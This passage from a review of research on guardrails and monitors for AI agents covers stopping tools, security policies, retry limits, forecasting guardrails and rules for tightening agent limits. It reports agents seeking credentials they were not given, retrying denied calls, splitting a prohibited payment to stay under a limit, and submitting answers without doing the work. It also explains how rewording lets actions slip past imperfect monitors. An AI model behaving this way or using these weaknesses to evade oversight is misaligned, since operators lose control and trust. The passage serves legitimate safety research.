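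| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% |

Persistence is less closely linked to unsafe requests than it appears from the averages. Haiku nearly always used up its budget but rarely made an unsafe request, while GPT-5.6 Sol always stopped before its budget ran out but made unsafe requests in 4.1 per cent of its runs. Models also differ so much that the averages are of little use for predicting how a new one would behave.

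Even without the tool, the agents could stop by ending the run and reporting that they had not verified the repair, and the Qwen models usually did. The improvement therefore came from either the tool's stated purpose or the instruction that came with it, not merely from being able to stop. The experiment always added both, so its results don't show which one was responsible.

Some of the fall in unsafe requests reflects shorter runs. With the tool, the agents made 55 per cent fewer calls after the marked step, so they had fewer chances to make unsafe requests. If such requests were equally likely at every call, shorter runs alone would have reduced the rate from 3.89 to about 1.75 per cent, but the observed rate was 0.68 per cent. Shorter runs would explain more of the fall if agents tend to make unsafe requests late, as Gemini did in the run above.

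The tool had a drawback when the obstacle was temporary. In one condition, the connection to the working environment failed twice and then recovered. Ten of 816 runs ended in a request for help without any repair, and nine of those were by GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all eight models, though, the share of successful repairs under temporary obstacles barely changed.

It also moved work to people. Nearly three-quarters of the runs that needed help ended in a ticket. An automated judge rated 26 per cent of the tickets as incomplete, nearly always because the agent had not fully described its progress. A person who has to reconstruct that progress from the log takes longer to answer, which matters if requests arrive in bursts, as Waymo's did.

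Chen and colleagues tried a simple monitor on the smaller Qwen model, which seldom asked for help. When the log contained a warning sign, such as repeated write failures on the same file, the monitor reminded the agent of what it had already observed and offered a partly completed ticket. The agent could still continue. In a separate test with 102 new tasks and five permanent obstacles, requests for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent of runs. After a request, the researchers removed the obstacle and let the agent use its remaining steps. Completed repairs rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

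Results for individual obstacles support the view that the reminder caused this. Requests for help rose from 4 to 79 out of 102 when the agent lacked permission to change the source code. When the connection had failed permanently, the monitor was designed to give no reminder, and requests went from 62 to 59.

### From faults to security policies

All these obstacles were faults in the environment, so applying the results to a monitor's decisions is an inference, though a reasonable one where faults and monitor decisions produce similar error messages. An agent might try to fix a fault but comply with a policy, in which case a monitor's refusal would lead to fewer unsafe requests than a fault would. A refusal may also leave other permitted routes to the goal, whereas the six permanent obstacles were meant to leave none.

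In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) imposed deliberate restrictions, which made their setup more like a monitor. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, adds security policies to an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. They tested twelve agents, each a model with its own software for using tools, at three levels of restriction. The first level added no restrictions, the second removed administrator rights, and the third also limited the network to approved sites and made most of the file system read-only. Each agent attempted each task three times at each level. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they encountered it only as ordinary errors. The results therefore do not show how agents respond to a rule they have been told about.

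Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose, by between 16.0 and 167.3 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in costs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, while its costs rose by only 21.4 per cent.

The policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, outcomes changed as follows.

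| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents stopped early barely more often, which fits the persistence in ImpasseBench. But runs counted as stopping early if they failed and were unusually short for their task, so this measure does not show whether an agent decided that it could not proceed.

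An agent that persists after a block may still be following the policy. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds within the policy, such as building a missing tool from source code. On one task, the agent's success rate held at 84 per cent while the median cost nearly tripled. On the other, the cost also tripled, but the success rate fell from 90 to 29 per cent.

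A blocked agent may also submit an answer without doing the work. One task asked for the number of tokens (units of text) in a dataset that agents could not reach under the strictest policy. In 13 runs, agents still submitted the correct number, and the automatic check accepted it. Davidovich and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the answer.

Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete logs had at least one denial. Runs with network denials averaged 10.5 of them, compared with an average of 1.4 denials in runs that were refused administrator rights and one in runs that were refused file system access. About 62 per cent of the network denials came from repeated attempts to reach a destination that the policy had already refused, and one run made 86 such attempts on a single destination. No agent repeated an attempt after an error that looked final, such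 as a message that the file system is read-only. Clear refusals may discourage retries, but software installers repeat failed network requests automatically, so the agents may not have chosen to retry.

On the tasks where the policy broke the standard solution, failed runs had 2.7 times as many denials as successful ones. Davidovich and colleagues warn that this association does not show that denials cause failures. Harder tasks can produce both more denials and more failures, and an agent that anticipates the policy triggers no denials. The overall losses and extra costs, however, are good evidence of the policy's effect, because they come from running the same agents on the same tasks with and without it.

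### Attempted and completed violations

A perfect guardrail reduces completed violations to zero whether or not the agent keeps attempting them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured attempts and completions separately in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited agents from transferring more than $1,000 at a time or splitting a larger payment. In one setting the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through.

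When the task required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 per cent of cases in the blocking setting and completed a prohibited transfer in 41 per cent of cases in the permissive setting. When asked to do the same things without tools, it never gave advice that broke the rules.

Nothing prevented violations in the permissive setting, so the gap between 82 and 41 per cent does not measure violations that enforcement suppressed, although Yu and colleagues interpret it that way. They also write that the models received identical information in both settings and ran without randomness, yet in their example the same prompt led to a different first action in each setting. The 82 per cent figure alone shows why counting only completed violations is misleading, since an operator who did so in the blocking setting would have seen none. The study covers two older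 models and one kind of task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents attempt violations.

Blocking an action does not change the model. The next run starts with the same tendency to attempt that action unless developers train on the blocked runs, as in the docking experiments with a backup controller. If someone then relaxes the guardrail because it has recorded no violations, violations can begin. The auditor in the first example made this mistake when she raised the monitor's threshold.

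Counting blocked calls as well would reveal the attempts, but a raw count mixes the agent's tendency to make them with its reaction to earlier blocks. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks every tool call against formally specified rules. In customer-service tasks where the guardrail gave no explanation for its denials, it blocked 983 calls, but only 620 were distinct actions and the rest were repeats.

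The first prohibited call in a run avoids this problem because the monitor has not yet intervened. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues started each agent from the same saved state, with and without the guardrail, and removed the randomness from its choices. They counted only the 83 per cent of paired runs that matched exactly up to the first block. LeanGuard would have stopped at least one call in 73 per cent of runs that contained an attack, but also in 76 per cent of harmless ones. The rate for harmless runs was so high largely because the policy in these tests did not allow the agents to change anything. The count of first attempts therefore also depends on how strict the rules are, so operators can compare counts only while the rules and the tasks stay the same.

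### Explaining a denial

Sankar and colleagues also tested whether explaining a denial changes what the agent does next. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, handled 278 simulated retail, airline and telephone-company tasks. A bare denial stated only that the tool call had not gone through, while an explained denial also gave the rule the call had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. LeanGuard enforced the same rules in both conditions.

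| Result | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Denials followed by the same call, blocked again | 30% | 22% |
| Blocked actions later completed within the rules | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The increase in blocked actions that agents later completed is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the increase in completed tasks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without a guardrail.

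More than nine out of ten blocked actions still never went through, and some of them should not have gone through. Of 1,613 denials based on the policy, 344 concerned actions the agent had already carried out or the policy did not allow. An explanation helps only when a permitted route exists and the model can follow it. The smallest model recovered 5 actions in each condition, while the largest went from 3 to 10.

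Chance makes the conditions harder to compare because each task ran only once per condition, with a simulated customer whose replies varied. For example, the largest model completed fewer tasks with explanations than with bare denials. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it completed only with bare denials, it received no denial in the explanation condition.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) go further with a system that names a permitted next step when it blocks an action. For example, if a company's travel rules require an agent to check the distance before booking a flight, and the agent tries to book first, the system blocks the booking and advises the agent to check the distance. The researchers found that an agent blocked without such advice can keep attempting blocked calls until it fails the task. MENTOR allows a call only if the agent could still finish the task within the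 rules afterwards, which is the same idea as the recoverable set that protects a vehicle.

MENTOR also blocks the agent's completion signal while a required step is outstanding. This prevents the agent from skipping steps, but it conflicts with the lesson of ImpasseBench. If an unexpected fault made the required step impossible, the agent would need another way to stop and ask for help.

Explaining why an action was blocked carries a risk, because information that helps an agent comply with a rule may also help it evade the rule. In Yu and colleagues' example, a model split a prohibited $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000 when nothing blocked it. A guardrail that explains the $1,000 limit must therefore also recognise split payments. In a simulated marketplace, *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) gives a seller agent feedback on its rejected offers but withholds the buyer's maximum price,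 which the seller could exploit.

### Limiting retries

Each retry costs money and gives a prohibited action another chance to get past an imperfect guardrail. Suppose a guardrail catches 90 per cent of prohibited actions and its errors on successive rewordings are independent. An agent allowed three attempts would get a prohibited action through 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), and an agent allowed ten would do so 65 per cent of the time. This matters most for guardrails that use a language model to assess each action, because a fixed rule returns the same result for the same call as long as nothing else has changed.

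Systems differ in how they handle the last failed attempt. In the marketplace, the seller may revise a rejected offer once, and after a second rejection it makes no offer in that round. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that permanently block the call once retries run out and send a person the full history. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives a message after a block that includes an explanation and permits it to either revise the action or decline the task.

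There is little direct evidence about the effect of limiting retries after a block. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary desktop tasks with hidden hazards, such as unrelated files that it could accidentally overwrite. The guardrail explained every block and allowed two retries before ending the run. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, while safe completions stayed at 28. The limit ended only two runs, one that had been unsafe without the guardrail and one that had been successful without it. The experiment had no version with unlimited retries, so it cannot isolate the limit's effect. The guardrail's main weakness was recognising danger, as it correctly classified only half of the actions from tasks of this kind.

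ImpasseBench shows that no single retry limit suits every obstacle. The temporary connection failure produced the same error twice and then cleared, while the permanent version produced it every time, so an agent could not tell them apart after two errors. Getting past the temporary failure took two retries, so a limit of one would have ended every recoverable run. But when Chen and colleagues made the software repeat failed calls automatically, up to twice, task success did not improve significantly under any of six obstacles. The Qwen agent in that test had already recovered from every temporary connection failure by itself.

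A limit on all attempts would also stop the legitimate workarounds that Davidovich and colleagues observed. For a guardrail with fixed rules, it makes more sense to limit only identical calls made while nothing relevant has changed, since those cannot succeed. The agent could still try a different method, or repeat the call after obtaining a missing approval.

Of these features, a permitted way to stop has the strongest evidence. It changed behaviour sharply in thousands of paired runs, although the obstacles in those runs were faults and the stopping tool always came with an instruction to use it. The evidence for explanations is moderate. With a real guardrail, they led to fewer repeated calls and more recoveries, but this was tested in only one family of fairly small models and showed no clear gain in completed tasks. A retry limit caps the number of attempts by definition, but whether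 it makes an agent's other actions safer has hardly been tested.

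## Guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A coding agent can usually do nothing without harm, but a car heading towards an obstacle keeps moving if the agent driving it refuses to steer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue from such cases that refusing is itself an action with consequences. A guardrail should therefore judge a proposed action by whether safety is still achievable afterwards, and supply a recovery action if it isn't.

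Suppose a shopping assistant must get a cart under a $50 budget. It has only two steps left before checkout and can remove one item in each. The cart holds items priced at $40, $30, $20, $15 and $10, which total $115.

| Next step | Cart after this step | Cheapest possible cart at checkout | Margin under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the $40 item | $75 | $45 | +$5 |
| Remove the $30 item | $85 | $45 | +$5 |
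| Remove the $20 item | $95 | $55 | −$5 |
| Remove the $15 item | $100 | $60 | −$10 |
| Remove the $10 item | $105 | $65 | −$15 |
| Nothing, because the guardrail blocks the action | $115 | $75 | −$25 |

A check that considered only the next cart would approve every removal, since each one brings the total closer to the budget, although only the first two leave a way to meet it. Removing the $10 item is a mistake that a guardrail should catch, but simply refusing it uses up a step and leads to a more expensive cart than the mistake would have.

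### The safety value function

The last column of the table is an example of what Pandya and colleagues call a safety value function. Let ℓ be the margin, the distance from failure, which is negative once the system has failed. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state of the world t steps from now, and z is the agent's internal representation of its situation, based on its recent observations and actions. The inner minimum picks out the worst future moment, and the outer maximum corresponds to an agent that does everything it can to make that moment less bad. The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has a positive margin but a negative value. In the shopping example, only the cart at checkout counts, so checkout is the worst moment.

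Leaving chance aside, the value of a single action a is

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(next state), V(next situation)}

This function defines both the guardrail's monitor and its fallback policy. The monitor allows the agent's action if Q is positive. Otherwise, the fallback policy performs the action with the highest Q.

The situations where V is at least zero correspond to the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture. A Simplex designer starts from a known backup controller and works out which situations it can recover from, whereas V is defined for the best possible fallback, which training then has to find. The rule also uses the same threshold for taking over and handing back control, so nothing in it prevents chattering.

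### Training the monitor and the fallback together

Pandya and colleagues call their guardrail ReGuard. They made it by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, through trial and error in a simulator. After each step, training moves the estimate of Q towards

(1 − γ) × ℓ(next state) + γ × min{ℓ(next state), highest Q in the next situation}

with γ set to 0.99. The weight on the immediate margin makes the repeated updates converge. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so many good steps can outweigh one disaster. Taking the minimum instead gives a negative value to any action that makes a disaster unavoidable, however well things go in between.

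The main test used a simulated car that had to pass two fixed obstacles at a constant 10 metres per second. Every half second, the driver read a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. For this task, the researchers extended the training target so that the fallback also headed for the end of the track. Training took 66 hours on one graphics processor. In the first comparison, each system drove alone throughout.

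| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The last two rows don't show how well current models would drive. In the third row, the same small model learned from the correct steering choices instead of another model's judgments and reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs, so most of its weakness came from those judgments.

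The researchers then let other Llama models drive with a guardrail in place. One baseline was a version of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, trained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. Its only response was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. The cars reached the goal no more often than with no guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driver.

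Giving the classifier a fallback hardly helped, even when the fallback was the model that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs by itself, because the alarm came too late. The car covers 5 metres in half a second, and its turning radius of 12 metres lets it move only about 1 metre sideways in that distance. By the time the next step would hit a wide obstacle, the car can no longer steer around it.

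ReGuard intervenes earlier because its value for each action accounts for what the fallback could do next. The value turns negative when ReGuard estimates that the fallback could no longer recover. A better fallback would therefore let the agent go closer to the obstacle, and a worse one would make the guardrail take over sooner. However, the estimate was too optimistic, and the monitor recognised only 56 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed.

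This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joint training because, unlike ReGuard's monitor, the classifier was trained separately and predicted only one step ahead. A separately trained monitor that predicted further ahead might have done as well. The comparison more strongly supports the conclusion that a monitor has to predict far enough ahead for the particular fallback it uses.

The shopping experiment is much smaller, with only eight starting carts. Each cart held up to ten items, and the agent could remove at most five to meet a $50 budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget from seven carts, and the untrained Llama models did so from four or five. With so few carts, ReGuard's lead over the Llama models could easily be luck, and GPT-4o matched ReGuard without any safety training for the task.

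In a final test, ReGuard could act only by advising a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering choice, so ReGuard only had to word the advice. It gave advice when its monitor raised an alarm, and safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who obeyed only urgent-sounding advice, they rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. For this driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote its instruction in capitals on 72.4 per cent of steps. A person might tire of such frequent urgency, but the simulated driver did not.

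### Forecasts from general-purpose models

ReGuard needs a simulator that reports the margin after every step, and few office tasks have one. An easier approach is to have a general-purpose language model predict an action's consequences. A model used this way is called a world model. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use one to predict an action's immediate effect and later consequences, and to score the risk. If the risk is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and proposes a different action. They report safety of more than 97.6 per cent on two benchmarks, and task performance up to 21.4 per cent better than with guardrails that consider only the present action.

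*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested designs of this kind in simulated digital workflows and household chores. It compared agents with no forecast, agents that could ask for a forecast and ignore it, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The same model normally chose the actions and made the forecasts. Each cell below gives the results for the three kinds of agent in that order.

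| Model | Digital: safety score | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success, % | Household: failed actions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 → 73.40 → 85.10 | 83.63 → 84.42 → 82.41 | 22.98 → 24.22 → 22.36 | 21.76 → 17.36 → 17.01 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 → 70.12 → 72.20 | 88.07 → 88.21 → 88.16 | 20.38 → 20.00 → 32.98 | 9.92 → 10.21 → 11.30 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 → 62.54 → 74.50 | 85.69 → 84.22 → 77.26 | 28.29 → 28.86 → 21.15 | 8.35 → 6.34 → 8.62 |
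| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 → 75.12 → 78.29 | 89.81 → 83.31 → 85.15 | 27.50 → 22.00 → 26.00 | 6.08 → 7.16 → 12.66 |

The safety score, out of 100, measures how well the agent followed rules about tools, files and information. Safe success means the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

In the digital tasks, blocking raised every model's safety score by 2.7 to 10.1 points, although two of the models completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, blocking raised Gemini's safe success by 12.6 points but lowered GLM's by 7.1.

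Many of the smaller differences are weak evidence that forecasts had an effect. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a forecast in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. Qwen's digital safety score without forecasts ranged from 76.81 to 78.79 across three sets of runs. The drop in Qwen's score with advice does look real, because the score fell again, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when two other models supplied the forecasts.

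Advice may lower safety by reassuring the agent. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast, which put the risk at zero. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. Across the digital tasks, agents changed their next action after about 90 per cent of forecasts, but at most 20 per cent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

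The failed actions in the last column are attempts that the simulator could not carry out, not safety violations. They doubled with blocking for GPT-5.6-Terra, possibly because it had to improvise alternatives. In another household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised switching the strip off, but the simulator offered no way to do that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, partly because the task required pouring. This was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail, which relies on a language model's judgement, allowed the retry even though the hazard had not changed. The run failed its safety check.

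Blocking also increased the amount of text that the models processed per task, by a factor of 6.31 in the digital tasks and 3.15 in the household ones. A small specialised forecaster avoids most of this extra computation. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in their tests.

### Longer horizons and corrupted forecasts

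Zhao and colleagues also scored the forecasts separately from the agents, by asking seven models to predict which later actions in recorded runs would break a safety rule. The models predicted up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and three in the household ones. As they looked further ahead, their accuracy often stayed high while the share of risky actions they caught fell, in several cases sharply after the first action. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that never warns is 90 per cent accurate.

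Some of this decline is unavoidable. To predict whether the sixth action will be risky, a forecaster has to guess the five actions after the current one, and the scoring counts a reasonable guess as wrong if the recorded agent did something else. ReGuard's value function avoids this problem by estimating whether a safe course of action exists, regardless of what the agent would do.

Another experiment altered the forecasts before they reached the agent and the guardrail. The results for Qwen in the digital tasks were as follows.

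| Forecast | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal, with blocking | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Replaced by a trial run of the action in a copy of the environment | 84.71 | 78.30 |

Zhao and colleagues take the fact that the safety gain survived as a sign that agents don't make proper use of the content of forecasts. But four of their five alterations, including the irrelevant text, left the original risk judgement in place, so the guardrail could still block the actions it considered risky. The results therefore show that Qwen's safety gain did not depend on the explanation, but it may still have depended on the risk judgement. When that judgement was reversed, the agent scored well on safety mainly because it got so little done. The pattern also varied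 between models, since irrelevant text lowered both of Gemini's scores.

A block can prevent harm without a good explanation, but the agent then has less idea how to continue. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave agents descriptions of the danger at risky moments in household tasks from the same benchmark. The agents chose the right precaution 90.4 per cent of the time when the description was correct, and 28.4 per cent when it gave both the wrong hazard and the wrong type of risk. This is consistent with Qwen's 10-point loss in task completion with irrelevant text.

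The trial runs show how much safer agents could be with better forecasts of the next step. They raised Gemini's safety score from 72.20 to 82.38 but barely changed Qwen's or GLM's. For those two models, either the harm came after the step tested or the agent used accurate information poorly.

### How far the results conflict

Zhao and colleagues did not test ReGuard. Like Pandya and colleagues, they found that language models without special training were poor at foreseeing danger. Their findings conflict more sharply with those of *SafePred*. They largely followed its design but used different benchmarks and got weaker results. ReGuard differs from that design in its training, its response to danger and its task, and any of these differences could explain why it did better.

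There is some evidence that training the forecaster helps. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecaster for a guardrail that removes dangerous tools from an agent's options before it chooses. On harmful requests, the agent's harm score was 0.19 with the full training and 0.26 without the stage that taught the forecaster how actions change the environment. In Lin and colleagues' test of slowly accumulating risk, their trained forecaster caught 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, while SafePred caught 37.0 per cent, though their forecaster had the advantage of training on other runs from the same benchmark.

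ReGuard also replaces a dangerous action with a recovery action it has learned, while the guardrails that Zhao and colleagues tested have the agent reconsider. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that made coding agents lose useful work in 55 of 300 runs, and identifies continuing safely after an intervention as the main unsolved problem. Lin and colleagues likewise list their system's lack of replacement actions as a limitation.

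The tasks are hard to compare. ReGuard's car had two fixed obstacles, three possible actions and an exact distance to failure at every step. An office workflow has many rules and many possible actions, and often no measure of how close the agent is to breaking a rule.

### Forecasts on states that the guardrail creates

High accuracy on recorded runs would not show that a guardrail's forecasts stay accurate once it intervenes, because its interventions take the system to states that the recordings may not contain. In the running example, the risk takes only even values while the system runs freely from 0, but it also takes odd values once the monitor intervenes. A forecaster could therefore be perfect on every recording of the free system and still be untested on odd values.

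*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports tests of one guardrail on recorded cases and on a live web agent. The guardrail made errors on 9 per cent of 12,000 recorded cases. In the live test, it blocked violations and asked the agent to try again. It stopped 72 per cent of the prohibited proposals, but the share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules rose only from 10.20 to 16.33 per cent. The two tests used different cases, so the gap could have other causes, but someone who saw only the offline result would have expected the guardrail to be far more useful. ReGuard learned by acting in its simulator, so its training included the consequences of its own recoveries.

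### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out why ReGuard did better, researchers could vary the forecaster and the response independently on the same tasks. The forecaster would be either a general-purpose model or one trained on simulated outcomes. After an alarm, the guardrail would either explain the problem and ask the agent for a new proposal or carry out a recovery action itself. The household benchmark would suit this experiment because it runs in a simulator and Choi and colleagues already have human-written precautions for its risky steps.

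Each comparison should start from the same moment. *StateGuard* (2026) describes how to do this for agents that analyse data, by replaying a recorded run exactly up to a chosen step, changing the action there, and letting the agent continue live. Researchers could branch each run at the first alarm and count later violations and finished tasks, so that the results cover the states that the intervention creates. The two forecasters would raise their first alarms at different steps, so researchers should branch at both.

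If the trained forecaster did better even when the agent had to find its own alternative, training would explain much of ReGuard's advantage. If the recovery actions helped no matter which forecaster raised the alarm, their absence would explain much of the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found. If neither made much difference, ReGuard's results probably come more from its simple track. The experiment would also need a version that blocks the same number of actions at random, since Qwen's score of 90.13 with reversed forecasts shows that a guardrail can look safe just by blocking actions.

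## Proposed rules for tightening, relaxing and stopping AI agents

The guardrails in the last two sections apply fixed limits to an agent's actions. Several proposals from 2026 would let a monitor change the limits while the agent works, for instance by lowering its tolerance for unusual behaviour, withdrawing a tool or stopping the agent. How well this works depends on how the agent responds to tighter limits, and the four proposals below rest on different assumptions about this response.

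### Limits that only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate, which can tighten an agent's limits by itself but leaves loosening them to a person. RiskGate compares three quantities with a limit. Drift is the distance between the agent's recent behaviour and a reference record. Disparity is the difference between how often RiskGate blocks requests from one group of customers and from everyone else. Instability concerns the part of RiskGate that learns its own thresholds. For each quantity,

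margin = (limit − measured value) / limit

A margin of 0 means that the quantity has reached its limit. The viability index is a weighted average of the three:

index = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × disparity margin + 0.2 × instability margin

In one of their worked examples, the margins start at 0.941, 0.920 and 0.833, which gives an index of 0.913.

RiskGate tightens a limit if the index falls below 0.3, if any margin reaches zero, or if a straight line fitted to the last 50 index values predicts that the index will soon reach zero. Each limit has a floor. If the agent is at the edge of the safe set and the relevant limit is already at its floor, RiskGate stops the agent.

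Marín and Chaudhary forbid automatic loosening mainly because an attacker could trigger it. With a drift of 0.06 and a limit of 0.085, the margin is 29 per cent. Raising the limit to 0.12 increases the margin to 50 per cent, so the agent looks safer although its behaviour is the same. They also argue that wrongly blocking an action differs in kind from wrongly allowing one. A person can later approve a payment that RiskGate blocked, but nobody can recover leaked data.

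A limit that moves in only one direction cannot oscillate. Suppose the monitor in the running example could lower its threshold of 6 in steps of 2 but never raise it. The threshold could change at most three times, to 4, 2 and 0. Above 0, the monitor would still switch the restriction on and off, because the rule prevents oscillation only in the limits, not in individual decisions. The system would run unrestricted on three steps out of five at thresholds of 6 and 4, on every second step at 2, and never at 0. If the monitor lowered the threshold to 0 by mistake, the system would stay restricted until an operator intervened.

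Restricting an agent too much can also lead to further restriction, because the margins depend on the limits. In the following example, the agent's drift stays at 0.05 and the other two margins at 0.920 and 0.833.

| Drift limit | Drift margin | Viability index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 41% | 0.65 |
| 0.060 | 17% | 0.53 |
| 0.045 | −11% | 0.39 |

After the second tightening, the drift exceeds its limit, which triggers a third. The falling index also makes the forecast worse. RiskGate could keep tightening until it stopped an agent whose behaviour had not changed.

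Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that tightening lowers the index, and they regard this as an error on the safe side. They also expect a tighter limit to compensate by blocking more actions, which would pull the agent's behaviour back towards the reference record. RiskGate avoids the spiral only if this effect is strong and fast enough. But blocking could have the opposite effect. Some of the blocked coding agents described earlier repeated refused calls and others built missing tools from source code, and both would make their tool use more unusual. Marín and Chaudhary leave the question to future work and did not evaluate RiskGate quantitatively.

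The ban on automatic loosening has an exception. The component that learns the thresholds can choose a looser one, and Marín and Chaudhary accept this because the component learns slowly and from evidence. But if it loosens a limit and the rest of RiskGate tightens it again, the limit can still oscillate. The learner also loses twice as much reward for a false alarm as for a missed anomaly, which favours looser limits, although Marín and Chaudhary call this asymmetry cautious. To rule out oscillation, a designer would have to stop the learner from choosing a limit looser than the tightest one set so far.

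Their example of a lending agent shows another weakness. The threshold learner gradually comes to block a minority group more often than other applicants. After 300 applications, the index is still 0.760, and its trend suggests it will reach zero after another 1,219. Disparity would exceed its limit after only 181 more, but the two healthy margins keep the average high. None of the three triggers fires, and RiskGate intervenes only because the operator has set a separate target for disparity. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but here it dangerously overstates the time left.

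They also prove that RiskGate always has a permitted action available, since stopping is always permitted. Their model ends when the agent stops and a person takes over, so it does not cover half-finished work or the effect on other systems that depend on the agent. In Waymo's case, those systems included ambulances and fire engines.

The rule best suits short tasks that attackers are likely to target, where stopping is harmless and an operator is readily available. In a deployment that runs for months, every false alarm leaves the limits tighter until someone reviews them.

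### Tightening at once and relaxing later

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) proposes limits that are slower to loosen than to tighten. His AAM/5C model is a conceptual design for large companies whose agents help run their computer systems, and he reports no measurements. Two people share responsibility for the policies the agents must follow. Either can immediately tighten a policy using restrictions it already provides for, but loosening one requires both signatures and a minimum waiting period (dwell time).

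This asymmetry fits the running example, where a minimum time was safe only in the restricted mode. It also removes RiskGate's main drawback, because a mistaken restriction does not have to last.

Goujon calculates a dwell time of about 12 seconds for a system with eight modes that switches only when another mode looks at least 10 per cent better. He takes the formula from Hespanha and Morse's work on switching between controllers, and presents the result as an order of magnitude because no one has shown that agents meet the formula's assumptions. The calculation also does not establish that 12 seconds is long enough, because that depends on how the agents behave under each policy.

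Because only relaxations are delayed, a system that alternates between a loose and a strict policy can change twice in each dwell time. A 12-second dwell time therefore allows one change every 6 seconds on average, and a designer who needs an average of 12 seconds between changes must set it to 24 seconds. Two human signatures will usually take longer than that, so the dwell time matters mainly if a company automates the approvals.

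Goujon lets restrictions skip the second signature because he thinks refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. But the coding agents sought credentials they had not been given when they could not finish their tasks, which is evidence that refusals can create one. A policy change also affects every agent in its scope at once, and if many of them then ask for help, they can create the kind of queue that delayed Waymo's cars. A company could reduce both risks by giving the agents a permitted way to stop and, unless an attack is under way, tightening the policy for a few of them first.

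This rule is best suited to a temporary threat. During an attack, one person can cut off access within seconds, and the company can restore it afterwards without letting the attacker influence the decision. Goujon's procedure for undoing a faulty policy also revokes the permissions that agents obtained under it.

### Restricting on an estimate of hidden risk

CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's framework, can tighten or loosen its restrictions as its estimate of the hidden risk changes. It infers that risk from behaviour, which its restrictions also change, so it has to distinguish an agent that has become safer from one that has merely had less opportunity to do harm.

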